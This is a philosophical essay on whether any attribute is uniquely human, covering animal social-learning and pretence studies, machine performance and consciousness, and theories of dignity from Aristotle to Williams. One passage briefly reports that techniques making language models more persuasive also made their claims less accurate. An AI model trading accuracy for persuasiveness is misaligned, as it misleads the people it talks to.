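van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, set such a test for 66 chimpanzees, in two groups, at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in a hole and push the drawer shut, and the box then released peanuts. About 75 balls lay nearby at all times. In three months no chimpanzee solved it, although both groups managed to break off the lid and help themselves.

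The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her. Over 39 two-hour sessions, 14 untrained chimpanzees learned the skill, each after seeing it done at least nine times. The skill spread according to who had watched whom. It was still hard to learn, and one chimpanzee, Renate, never succeeded despite watching 406 times, although another, Rachel, needed only nine observations. A theft at the university destroyed the evidence of hundreds of failed attempts in the first phase, and only 71 videos from one group remain.

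On the same day, *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar result in an animal with a far smaller brain. To reach sugar solution under the lid of a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened a box. When 15 untrained bees each foraged beside a trained one, five learned to open the box. Only two of the five met the researchers' standard for proficiency, which was opening ten or more boxes by themselves.

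These experiments seriously weaken the claim that only humans can learn what they could not invent. They do less to weaken the broader claim that only humans have cumulative culture, because people invented the skill in both cases. Bridges and colleagues could train their demonstrators only after putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. The experiments do not show that a group of animals would ever produce a skill that none of them could invent alone. In an earlier experiment, homing pigeons did improve their routes as newcomers replaced experienced birds, but a single pigeon could in theory have found the final route.

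However, in *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees at the same Zambian sanctuary did not learn to make or use a sharp flake under any of six social learning conditions. Four animals are too few to show what the species cannot do, but the contrast with the vending machine experiment suggests that success depends heavily on the task.

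Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, think human culture is unique because it has no built-in stopping point. They compared it with animal cultures and with other things that animals pass on, such as chemical changes that affect how genes work, and concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to us. Humpback whale songs, for example, grow more complex over time. Each new leafcutter queen takes a mouthful of her mother's fungus to start her own colony, and over millions of years the fungus in the nests has become genetically different from its wild relatives.

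In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suspects that other animals cannot easily imagine long sequences or subgoals, and that this limits what their cultures can become. He gives the example of making breakfast for his sons. Getting out the pots, cooking and serving are all subgoals, and each has its own steps to carry out in order.

This is a hypothesis about minds, based on comparing many species, and it has not yet had a test as direct as the puzzle boxes. It is also hard to prove that any process can continue indefinitely. Our early relatives made stone handaxes in much the same way for over a million years, and an observer at the time might reasonably have concluded that their culture had reached its limit.

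### Shared intentions and pretence

Tomasello also proposed that humans alone form shared intentions. When two people carry a sofa upstairs, each intends that they do it together and knows that the other intends it too. If one walks off halfway, the other is entitled to complain. In 2006 Felix Warneken, Frances Chen and Tomasello compared toddlers with three young chimpanzees in games that needed two players. When the adult partner stopped playing, the toddlers tried to bring the adult back into the game, but the chimpanzees never did.

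Later work makes the gap look smaller. Raphaela Heesen and colleagues (2021) studied 1,242 bouts of grooming and play among bonobos and chimpanzees, looking for the small courtesies people use to begin and end a joint activity. Bonobos exchanged signals and looked at each other before 90% of their play bouts, and chimpanzees before 69%. Both species also usually signalled before leaving. The apes may do this because they have some sense of a joint commitment, but they may also do it because leaving abruptly could start a fight, so the evidence is only suggestive.

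Pretence is the ability to imagine that something is true while knowing it is not, as a child does when she drinks from an empty cup at a dolls' tea party. Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested this ability in an ape who could respond to spoken English. According to Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, an experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then pretended to pour the juice from one cup back into the jug, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He pointed to the correct cup 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nobody rewarded him or told him whether he was right during these trials.

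To test whether he thought there was real juice in the cup, the researchers offered him a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice, and he chose the real juice 77.8% of the time. In a third experiment, he located a pretend grape in 68.9% of trials.

Kanzi grew up among people and learned to communicate with printed symbols, so Bastos and Krupenye claim only that the capacity is within reach of "at least, an enculturated ape". His results show that a bonobo brain can do this, but not that wild bonobos do. He died in March 2025, so nobody can repeat the test with him. The Harvard psychologist Paul Harris adds that Kanzi followed a game that people had started, whereas two-year-olds routinely start their own.

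### Moral agency

A moral agent can judge its own conduct by reasons it accepts as binding, and can therefore deserve praise or blame. An animal can help others without being a moral agent. In 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason showed that rats will open a restrainer to free a trapped companion, but a rat might do so because it finds the companion's distress unpleasant, without any idea that it ought to help.

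A closer test is whether animals enforce rules on behalf of others. Katrin Riedl and colleagues (2012) let chimpanzees collapse a platform to deprive a thief of stolen food. Dominant chimpanzees punished those who had stolen from them, but not those who had stolen from others, even when the victim was a relative. People do punish on behalf of strangers, in experiments and in courts.

Punishing others is only one sign of a moral sense. The philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that animals can act from moral emotions such as compassion without being responsible for what they do. His position fits the evidence well, and it implies that moral motivation existed before humans did. The uniquely human part of morality, if there is one, would then be the ability to ask whether a motive is good. Human infants can't do this either, so moral agency, like language, is not universal among humans.

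### Performing a task and having the attribute

Machines fall short in different places. They do best at the intellectual tasks that animals cannot attempt.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had people hold five-minute text conversations with a human and a language model at the same time, then say which was the human. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, people chose it 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual human. In mathematics, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and mathematicians have since begun to use AI on research problems. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion by having 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In debates where GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent and the two sides were not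 equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time.

What these results show depends on the attribute. In mathematics, performance is nearly all that matters. A proof is valid no matter who or what wrote it, and a system that reliably finds new proofs has the ability to find them, even if it doesn't enjoy them. Performance also demonstrates the ability to persuade, but not sincerity, which we usually expect from someone who is trying to change our minds. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found, in experiments with nearly 77,000 people, that the techniques that made language models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

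Language is a less clear case. A system that can answer whatever is said to it can combine words in open-ended ways, which bonobos seem unable to do. Philosophers still disagree about whether such a system means anything by its words, partly because they disagree about what meaning requires. Some think it is enough to use words in the right relations to one another, while others think a speaker must also have had contact with the things the words are about. A person who has read every book on the sea but never seen water can say a good deal about it, but most of us would feel that she was missing something.

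Performance is even weaker evidence of moral agency. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column *The Ethicist*. But giving good advice doesn't show that the adviser follows it. To establish that a machine is a moral agent, we would want to know whether it acts on the same principles when nobody is checking, whether it can recognise that it acted wrongly, and whether it makes sense to blame it. Experiments can investigate the first question, but the answer to the last depends on one's theory of responsibility.

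In Kronfeldner's view, a machine could enter the moral community. She holds that a being can qualify by belonging to the human species, or by being similar enough to its members to deal with them in morally and politically adequate ways. A reviewer points out that humanoid robots and highly educated apes might qualify in the second way.

Evidence of pretence can differ greatly between animals and machines. A chatbot will keep track of imaginary juice much more reliably than Kanzi did. But the experiment with real juice worked because Kanzi wanted juice, so his choice showed that he could tell real juice from imaginary juice. A text-only system can't be offered real juice, so researchers can't run the same control on it. In animal studies, researchers have to rule out simple tricks that look like thought, and with language models they also have to check whether the system is reproducing what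 people have written about thinking.

Machines have also contributed to human culture. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that human play became better and more original after AlphaGo began to win. The players learned from machines, though AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games. These results do not show whether machines could sustain an open-ended culture without people.

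### Consciousness

Performance is least informative about consciousness, which here means having experiences such as tasting coffee or feeling a toothache. Consciousness is almost certainly not unique to humans. In New York in 2024, scientists and philosophers declared that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. The case for animals rests on shared ancestry, similar nervous systems and behaviour that nobody taught them. Machines have no such ancestry or nervous systems, and their behaviour comes largely from training on human writing.

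Researchers have therefore started to look inside AI systems for the kind of organisation that theories link to consciousness. One of the most influential theories is the global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once without our noticing. Information competes for a place in a small shared workspace, and becomes conscious when it enters and is made available to all these processes. A driver deep in conversation may steer for miles without noticing the road, but if a child steps out, the sight of her becomes available to memory, speech and planning together.

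Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) turned the theory into a checklist for machines. A system needs specialised parts that work in parallel, a workspace of limited capacity that information must compete to enter, a way to broadcast the workspace's contents to all the parts, and the ability to use the workspace to call on different parts in turn. Most language models have an internal channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but Butlin and colleagues doubted that it qualifies, because it has no narrow bottleneck. They judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical obstacle to building one that met more of the conditions.

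A model might nonetheless develop a workspace in training that its designers did not plan. The evidence would be a small set of internal states that the model can report, keep active and use in many tasks, while most of its processing goes on without them. Researchers could alter one of those states and see whether the model's reports and reasoning change to match. Finding such a workspace would be a discovery about how the model works, and according to the workspace theory it would count in favour of consciousness.

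Finding a global workspace in an AI model would not settle whether the model is conscious, because workspace theory is itself in dispute. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of competing theories, published a joint test on 256 people. Some results contradicted important predictions of workspace theory, and others contradicted its main rival, integrated information theory. The two theories also disagree about machines. According to workspace theorists, the right organisation may be enough for consciousness, whatever hardware it runs on. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, and a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even if it perfectly simulated a human brain.

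Asking the model does not help much, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings and can produce the signs of an inner life whether or not they have one. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the "gaming problem". Some experiments can bypass it, but their results so far are modest. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic (2025) planted the internal pattern for a concept in models' processing and asked whether they noticed an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The text of the conversation gave it no clue, so it had some access to its own internal states. As Lindsey stresses, a system could have that kind of access and still feel nothing.

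Several of the distinctive attributes on Santoro and Monin's list, such as love, happiness and desire, seem to involve feeling. A machine that is not conscious would lack these, however well it talks about them. There is currently no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious, which is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes that a successor could have experiences of its own.

### A combination, a degree or a history

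Most traits proposed as uniquely human appear in part in some other animal, so what is unique may be their combination. In *Human Nature*, Ramsey rejects sorting traits into those that belong to our nature and those that do not, and looks instead at how traits cluster. Having a unique combination does not by itself make humans special, because every species has one. A platypus, for example, lays eggs, produces milk and has a venomous spur. The human combination is more interesting because its parts strengthen one another. Language makes teaching easier, teaching lets skills accumulate, and accumulated skills give people more to talk about.

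A difference of degree can also have large effects. Suppose one child has memorised the numbers up to twenty and another has grasped that one can always add one more. On a test they may differ by a single number, but only the second can keep counting indefinitely. Morgan and Feldman's open-endedness could be like this. If so, Darwin could be right that the underlying abilities differ only in degree, and Tomasello could be right that the results differ in kind.

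History may better explain what sets humans apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* notes that there may have been a long gap between the first anatomically modern humans and the first who behaved like modern people. If so, bodies like ours were not enough for modern behavior, and part of what now seems characteristically human built up later. Some of it could be lost without any change in our genes. History also separates us from machines in a way that better engineering cannot change. A machine may one day match every human ability, but it will have acquired many of them from what people had already said and done.

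The table rates the evidence that animals and machines have each attribute. "Strong" means that few informed people dispute the claim, "moderate" that one or two good studies support it, and "weak" that a simpler explanation fits the evidence about as well.

| Candidate | Other animals | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Combining meanings | Moderate, in bonobos | Strong |
| Open-ended language | None found | Strong for use, disputed for understanding |
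| Learning skills one could not invent | Moderate, in chimpanzees and bumblebees | Strong, though mostly from human examples |
| Open-ended culture | None found | Weak without people, though machines add to human culture |
| Shared intentions | Weak to moderate, in great apes | Weak, though machines can coordinate on tasks |
| Pretence | Moderate for following it, in one bonobo | Strong for performance, unknown for imagination |
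| Advanced mathematics | None found | Strong |
| Persuasion by argument | None found | Strong for effect, weak for sincerity |
| Moral agency | Weak, though some animals help others | Weak, though the advice is often good |
| Consciousness | Strong in mammals and birds, moderate in some others | Weak, with no agreed test |

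## Whether an attribute is valuable because only humans have it

Suppose some human attribute, such as open-ended culture, really does exist nowhere else. Whether anyone should protect it is a further question, and people often answer it with an argument like this:

1. This attribute is unique to human beings.
2. Whatever is unique to human beings is valuable.
3. So people should preserve this attribute.

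"Human Uniqueness and Human Dignity," a chapter in the US President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008), treats dignity as a concept that describes what is distinctively human and commands special moral attention. *AI and Human Dignity*, a blog post on Patheos, argues from a similar premise that whatever is sacred about us cannot simply be our rationality, because AI can now outdo people at logic and problem solving.

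The premise that whatever is unique to humans is valuable is false if taken literally. In nature, smallpox infected only humans. The World Health Organization declared it eradicated in 1980, and nobody thinks humanity lost something precious. Anyone who wants to keep the premise has to explain how uniqueness could make an attribute valuable, or at least be a sign that it is. Perhaps a unique attribute is precious in the way that rare things are, or shows what human beings are for or who we are.

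### What human beings are for

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asked what a good human life consists in. He observed that a flute player or a sculptor does well by doing a particular kind of work well, and asked whether human beings as such also have a characteristic work, or function. He ruled out staying alive and growing, which plants also do, and perceiving, which horses and oxen also do. That left an active life guided by reason. He concluded that the human good is rational activity done well, which means virtuously, and over a complete life, as *The Concept of Ergon* (Baker, 2015) translates it.

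Aristotle can cross out growth and perception only if our function must be something that other living things lack. In 1972 the British philosopher Bernard Williams asked what else would pass that test. His list, which Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle’s Function Argument*, quotes, includes making fire, having sex without regard to season, despoiling the environment and killing things for fun. If being distinctive made an activity our proper work, a good person would do as much of all this as possible. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people should devote themselves to inventing jokes if a sense of humour turned out to be the only thing unique to them. (Bonobos also mate all year round, so sex may not belong on Williams's list, but making fire probably does, and it is nobody's moral ideal.)

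Williams also doubted that distinctiveness favours reason over feeling. A course page from Pomona College quotes his remark that being helplessly in love is as distinctively human as rationally approving of someone's moral character. Aristotle had trouble reserving his chosen human function, reason, for humans alone. He thought its highest use was contemplation, but *Aristotle on Divine and Human Contemplation* points out that he said divine beings contemplate too.

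Korsgaard thinks critics have misunderstood what Aristotle meant by a function. On her reading, a thing's function is how it does what it does, not its purpose. Human beings do things by making rational choices. When a woman decides to look after her father because she thinks it worth doing, acting on that choice is part of her good, not just a cause of it.

This makes better sense of Aristotle's conclusion, but it makes uniqueness nearly irrelevant. Korsgaard reports that other philosophers had challenged Aristotle by asking whether reasoning would be any less our function if dolphins or Martians also reasoned. On her account it would not be, because the woman would still run her life by choosing. Plato had defined a thing's function as what one can do only, or best, with that thing. By that definition, a pruning knife loses its function if someone invents a better tool for pruning vines.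 If human minds had functions only in this sense, they might lose theirs to a machine that deliberated better than we do.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka keeps the idea that a good life develops human nature, but rejects uniqueness as the test of what belongs to that nature. In *Perfectionism* (1993), he considers properties that are distinctive of humans, essential to them, or both, and settles on those that are essential and that humans can have only because they are living things. Hurka (2014) recalls in *Five Questions about Normative Ethics* that he hoped to revive the old theory with Saul Kripke's account of essential properties. On Kripke's account, gold must have the atomic number 79, so a yellow metal with any other number is not gold.

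Hurka's test excludes the activities on Williams's list, such as lighting fires and killing for fun. A people who never did these things would still be human, so the activities are not essential and developing them does nobody any good. The test's restriction to living things also excludes trivial properties, such as taking up space, which people share with bricks. Hurka thinks that what remains is the healthy working of the body and the ability to form and act on complex beliefs and plans. That ability would be no less essential to humans if a machine acquired it too. Fletcher observes in *Perfectionist Theories of Well-Being* that a uniqueness test could leave humans with no nature at all, because every human capacity might also exist in something else.

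Reason may not be essential to being human, as newborn babies and Hull's doubts about essences suggest, and this is a problem for Hurka. He could appeal instead to traits that are typical of humans, but he would then need another argument that developing those traits is good. He shows that a theory of the human good doesn't have to rely on uniqueness, but he doesn't show that it can rely on essence instead.

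### Whether rarity makes an attribute valuable

Scarcity affects price. Collectors pay a great deal for rare stamps, and translators can't charge as much once machines translate well. But it is much harder to believe that the final value of reason or love depends on how many beings have it.

Suppose a woman comforts her brother after his divorce, and the next day astronomers discover a distant planet whose inhabitants have been reasoning, joking and caring for one another for a million years. If kindness were valuable because it is scarce, the discovery would make what she did less valuable, though nothing about that evening has changed. By the same reasoning, people could make human language more valuable by exterminating bonobos, if bonobos' paired calls count as a form of language. Hardly anyone would accept either conclusion.

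Some goods depend on other people not having them. Only one team could be the first to climb Everest, and a mathematician who has worked on a problem for ten years loses the honour of being first if a machine solves it a week before she does. She can still understand the proof, and her understanding is no worse. Superintelligent AI could take away many such honours, which would matter to the people who had built their lives around them, without making human thought itself less valuable.

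Scarcity affects how urgent it is to save something. *Beowulf* survives in a single medieval manuscript, which a fire damaged in 1731. Anyone there who cared about poetry should have rescued it before a book that existed in a thousand copies. Once scholars had transcribed and printed the poem, a second fire could no longer have destroyed it, but the poem was as good as before.

The same may be true of human attributes. Suppose people and machines each have a one in ten chance of losing the ability to do mathematics. If the two losses are independent, the chance that both will lose it is one in a hundred. But if machines would stop working whenever people lost the ability, the chance is still one in ten. So machines that do mathematics make it less urgent to preserve human mathematics only to the extent that they could keep doing it without us.

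Even then, the comparison with a manuscript is incomplete, because most human attributes are good for the people who have them. Someone losing her memory gets no comfort from hearing that plenty of other people can remember. *Consequentialist Perfectionism* (Haji, 2010) states Hurka's fundamental principle as promoting the greatest development of the nature of all humans. A perfect copy of human reasoning stored in a machine would do nothing to satisfy that principle if people had stopped reasoning.

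### Kateb on human stature

The political theorist George Kateb thinks uniqueness matters because it shows what kind of beings we are. In *Human Dignity*, Kateb (2011) divides dignity into the equal status of every individual and the superior stature of the human species. He calls dignity an existential value, meaning that it concerns properly recognizing what people are, not reducing their suffering. *Two or Three Concepts of Dignity*, in the Jewish Review of Books, gives his example of a "brave new world" in which people live narrow, contented lives on drugs. He does not call this world immoral, because nobody is badly hurt, but he thinks it violates human dignity.

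Kateb believes that humans are the only species partly outside nature, because language lets us create a second, artificial world and makes us free and unpredictable in a way no other animal is. He ranks humanity highest simply because it is the only species like this. He also thinks that only humans can look after nature, learn the truth about it and admire it, and that doing so is their task. Without any mind to know them, he writes, the earth and the universe "might as well not exist".

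Debes (2011), in a review also titled *Human Dignity*, thinks Kateb needed to show only that human beings are distinctive and went too far in trying to show that they are superior. Being distinctive is not enough to make someone superior. A fingerprint distinguishes one woman from billions of other people, but nobody admires her for it. Kateb argues for superiority on the grounds that people can create things, choose freely and wonder at the stars. These are good reasons to admire human beings, but they would be just as good if another species could do the same.

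Machines make the step even riskier. Kateb acknowledges that his case for stewardship assumes that ours is the only mind in the universe, or the only one we could ever have access to, and that things would be different if another kind of mind came into being. An AI system that consciously admired the night sky would be such a mind. Admiring the sky would still be worthwhile for people, but nature could be admired without them.

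A reviewer in Commonweal asks whether Kateb's view implies that people who are better at self-reflective thought and agency have more dignity. Kateb insists that all individuals are equal, but he does rank species. If humanity ranks above chimpanzees because of its language and free creativity, a superintelligent system with more of both would rank above humanity. An argument meant to defend people against replacement by machines would then support replacing them.

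Part of the appeal to identity survives these objections. A family that sings together at every gathering may treasure the habit as part of who they are, and they have no reason to stop treasuring it if they learn that the neighbours sing too. People can likewise value reason, love or music as part of who they are without supposing that only humans have them.

### Attributes that are distinctive and bad

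Ask Philosopher's *Aristotle on the ‘proper function’ of an object* (2015) mentions genocide and humour as things besides reason that might be peculiar to humans. Whether genocide is peculiar to us depends on how we describe it. Chimpanzees at Ngogo, in Uganda, killed members of a neighbouring group over several years and then took over some of their land. But no chimpanzee has drawn up lists of victims or persuaded others that the victims deserved to die. In January 1942, fifteen Nazi officials met at Wannsee, in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Cruelty organised in this way needs language, planning and cooperation among strangers, and as far as anyone knows, only humans have practised it.

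Ask a Philosopher answers that such attributes either depend on reason or extend something other animals already do, so Aristotle was still wise to choose reason. But if extending an animal ability disqualifies an attribute, Darwin would say that it disqualifies reason too. And if genocide depends on reason, the same capacity helps people run both hospitals and death camps. Williams made a similar point about our awareness that others have feelings like our own. Both kind people and torturers need it, since a torturer has to know what will hurt.

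A more promising reply is that people should preserve the capacity and prevent its misuse. Most of us would rather live among people who understand one another's feelings but are sometimes cruel than among people who cannot understand them at all. This seems right, but because such understanding makes friendship and comfort possible, not because of how many other species have it.

Appealing to essential attributes instead of distinctive ones does not fully solve the problem either. Hurka can say that cruelty is not essential to being human, but he also rejects the traditional view that perfecting oneself necessarily involves treating other people well. If he is right, a general who plans a massacre brilliantly may be developing an essential capacity, and we have to look beyond human nature to explain why he should not plan it.

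Humans may be the only beings that have ever practised torture. If the last government to use it gave it up, no one would have even a weak reason to preserve a small amount of it.

### Dignity and price

People often use "human dignity" to mean a special worth that nothing else has. Kant uses "dignity" more exactly in the *Groundwork*, where he says that whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while whatever has dignity is "raised above all price" and has no equivalent. A hotel that loses a guest's umbrella can buy her another, but if its faulty wiring kills her, no other person can replace her.

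Kant's phrase "no equivalent" means that a person can't be exchanged for anything else, not that a person is unique. Even if two people were alike in every respect, it would be wrong to trade one for the other. Korsgaard explains in *Fellow Creatures* that the humanity Kant forbids us to treat merely as a means is our rational nature. A Martian or a machine with the same nature would therefore have dignity too, and people would have no less of it as a result.

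Kant's view therefore strongly protects human beings without making them special. It protects each person rather than the total amount of reason in the world. Kant would say that someone who killed a thousand people and built a thousand equally rational machines had treated each victim as replaceable by an equivalent, even if the killer claimed that nothing of value had been lost.

Others use the word "dignity" far more loosely, and some ethicists would like to rely on it less. Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, suggest that focusing on concrete values such as autonomy and equality may be more productive. That would often help. Hospital staff, for example, don't have to agree on what dignity is before checking whether their software lets patients refuse a treatment. It would help less in deciding whether an AI system could have the same standing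 as a person, since people who agree about autonomy may still disagree about that.

### The definition in *Genesis*

In *Genesis* (2024), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the technology executives Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt take the opposite approach and try to define dignity for an age of AI. They say that without a shared definition, people could not tell when AI was eroding human dignity, or whether an AI had acquired dignity of its own. They propose that dignity belongs to creatures who are born vulnerable and mortal, and are therefore full of insecurity and fear. Despite their natural inclinations, these creatures can and do freely choose what they think is good over what they think is evil.

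They say an AI likely could not have dignity under this definition, because AIs are not born, do not die, feel no insecurity or fear, and have no natural inclinations or individuality that would make ideas of good and evil their own. They call the definition imperfect and invite people to amend it, so it is fair to test each part.

Being born seems to be the least important condition. If doctors one day grew a baby in an artificial womb, she might not have been born in the ordinary sense, but nobody should respect her any less. Perhaps "born" is meant to cover any creature that begins life weak and dependent, but then it no longer clearly excludes machines, since an AI system also depends on others to build and run it.

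Mortality distinguishes people from machines more clearly, because engineers can copy a program and restore it after shutting it down. But the difference may not last, and dignity may not depend on it. If medicine stopped a person from ageing, she could still be killed, so she would still be mortal. If she became impossible to kill, she would need less protection from murder, but it would still be wrong to enslave or humiliate her.

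Neuroscientists have studied a woman known as S.M., whose amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear, was destroyed by disease. She handled snakes and walked through a haunted house without being frightened, though she did panic when researchers had her breathe air rich in carbon dioxide. Even if she had never felt fear, she would have had no less dignity. The idea that dignity requires fear probably appeals to people because they believe, more broadly, that a being with dignity must be able to feel something. Whether a machine could feel anything is the unsettled question of machine consciousness. If one could, it would be odd to require fear in particular, since the ability to be terrified would not obviously benefit the machine.

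The condition about natural inclinations is meant to ensure that choosing the good is a real choice. A man who returns a lost wallet when he badly needs the money has overcome an inclination to keep it. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt think an AI has no inclinations of its own to overcome. Developers shape an AI's inclinations through training, but genes, parents and schools shape a person's, and we still call them her own. To exclude machines, the definition would need a criterion for what makes an inclination one's own, and it has none.

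The requirement that creatures actually choose the good, and not merely be able to, is the hardest to apply to human beings, because it makes dignity an achievement that a lifelong criminal might never manage. Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt worry about a person who is conscious but unresponsive, and suggest that dignity, once earned, might never be lost. This would still leave out a newborn baby, who has not yet earned it. Pope Leo, quoted in Catholic Outlook's *Pope Leo’s challenge to profit-driven progress*, avoids the difficulty by holding that every human being has dignity simply by existing.

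Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt compare AI systems to literary characters. Hamlet seems to brood and hesitate, but he is a combination of words that feels nothing and can never make a new choice. The comparison is a useful warning against taking a chatbot's stories about its childhood at face value. It works less well for choice, because Hamlet says the same lines every night, while an AI system can respond to situations nobody has described before. The character a chatbot presents may well be fictional, but something produces the character's words. In the theatre, that is an actor, who has dignity whatever part he plays. To find out whether an AI has dignity, one would have to examine the system behind the character, and we can learn very little about that system from the comparison with Hamlet.

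## Whether being human matters in itself

Definitions of dignity that depend on some attribute, such as fear or the free choice of good over evil, tend to exclude people whom almost everyone wants to protect. In *The Human Prejudice*, a 2002 lecture at Princeton, Bernard Williams argued that no such attribute is needed because being human is itself a reason for special concern. He had earlier called this view humanism. Its main rival is personism, which holds that moral status depends on properties such as sentience or rationality, regardless of species.

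Critics of humanism call it speciesism. The animal rights advocate Richard Ryder coined the word, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer defines speciesism as a bias in favour of the interests of one's own species and against those of other species, as quoted in Hear This Idea's *Peter Singer on Speciesism, Lockdown Ethics, and Controversial Ideas*.

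The dispute began over animals, but it also applies to superintelligent AI. If a machine had the properties that personists value, they would have to give it the same standing as a person, and perhaps a higher one, while humanists could still put people first.

### Williams's argument

Williams began with the idea that human beings have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Renaissance admirers of human excellence thought this importance was high. Martin Luther thought people were wretched and fallen, but that their condition was a central concern of God's. Bertrand Russell dwelt on how small and brief human life is beside the universe, and Williams suspected that he too was rating humanity's importance, and putting it very low. Williams thought there was no such rating, high or low, because the universe has no point of view from which to give one.

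That leaves the points of view of actual creatures, and human beings are certainly important from ours. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking what they are like. According to Williams, this shows only that humans are more important to us than other creatures are, and doesn't commit us to thinking that they are more important in an absolute sense.

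Williams agreed that our language, culture and technology set us far apart from other animals, but he doubted that these achievements explain why we act on this preference. Farmers, for example, spray insects to protect their crops, although the variety of insects is one of the most amazing products of evolution. To justify the spraying by our achievements, we would have to claim that it is better for culture to flourish than for insects to, and not just better from our point of view. If we say only that culture matters a great deal to us, we are expressing a human preference without giving independent support for it.

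Williams thought personists had the same difficulty. Singer holds that killing a person is more serious than killing most animals because persons are rational, self-aware and autonomous. Williams asked why these properties should be morally relevant when being human is not. If personists answer that we care about rationality, the same reason would make being human relevant, because we also care about human beings. If they answer that the world is better with rationality in it, they too are relying on the universe's point of view.

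Singer is a utilitarian, so his own answer is that persons can suffer in special ways. Utilitarians often explain their impartiality by imagining an ideal observer who knows about all the suffering in the world and cares about it equally. Williams thought that being this observer for even a few seconds would be an unbearable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on that knowledge would destroy the planet to end the suffering.

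Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes replies from Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who both object that the observer would also take in the world's happiness and might well want life to go on. Grau, who defends Williams, answers that no sane and decent being could bear so much suffering, however much joy came with it. He may be right, but impartiality doesn't require feeling everything at once. A hospital manager can decide that pain on one ward counts as much as the same pain on another without feeling the pain of all ten thousand patients.

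Williams is more convincing when he argues that every justification has to stop somewhere. If a personist can stop at "she is rational", it is hard to see why a humanist cannot stop at "she is human".

This puts humanism and personism on the same footing, but it doesn't show that humanism is true. The university teaching notes on the lecture, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, point out that people who deny that humans matter more are also judging from a human point of view. Singer could therefore give up the ideal observer and say that he cares about suffering wherever it occurs. Grau accepts that Williams has no real argument against someone who values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such.

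### The wiser aliens

On Earth, nobody has to state their loyalty to the human species, because no other creature can argue with us about it. Williams therefore imagined intelligent visitors from space. If they came to destroy us, we would defend ourselves, and if they proposed to eat us, he thought it would be crazy to debate their rights.

Williams then imagined nicer visitors. In one version they are kind and helpful but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live closely with us. In another they look pleasant enough and are much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they plan to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our customs. Williams expected people to divide into collaborators, who accept the aliens' reasons, and resisters, who organise under a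 slogan such as "Defend humanity".

In the last version, the aliens are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They have studied our history and concluded that we will never reform and that their part of the universe will not improve until we are gone. Williams didn't claim that wise aliens would have to think this. But if the aliens did, people who accept only principles that every rational being could share might have to agree. Such people could not be sure that any hesitation they felt was more than another self-serving prejudice. Williams wrote that the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

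Williams compared the resisters to the Basques defending their identity against a larger group. Although "Basque" is not an ethical concept, loyalty to one's people is, and so is loyalty to one's species. He thought we already act on loyalty to our species whenever we give someone special consideration because they are human, and that the aliens would only force us to say so.

Singer replies, in a passage Grau quotes, that he would be on the side that does what is right. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge could find no alternative to removing humanity, but if that were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he would reject the tribal instinct and accept the verdict. Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest, even if morality favoured the aliens. Grau objects that appealing to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether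 an impartial morality could justify resistance. Savulescu also allows that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

Some impartial moralities can justify resisting the aliens. Kant held that dignity can't be traded for anything else, so a Kantian could resist because the aliens plan to kill innocent people to improve the universe. She would object just as strongly if they planned to remove some other rational species. The case is therefore a serious problem for utilitarians, but it doesn't show that resisting requires a special loyalty to human beings.

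A rescue tests that loyalty better. Suppose a fire traps a human stranger in one room and an equally intelligent and gentle alien in another, and a firefighter can reach only one. A strict personist would say she should toss a coin. On Williams's view, she could save the human because he is one of us, without supposing that the alien's life is worth less.

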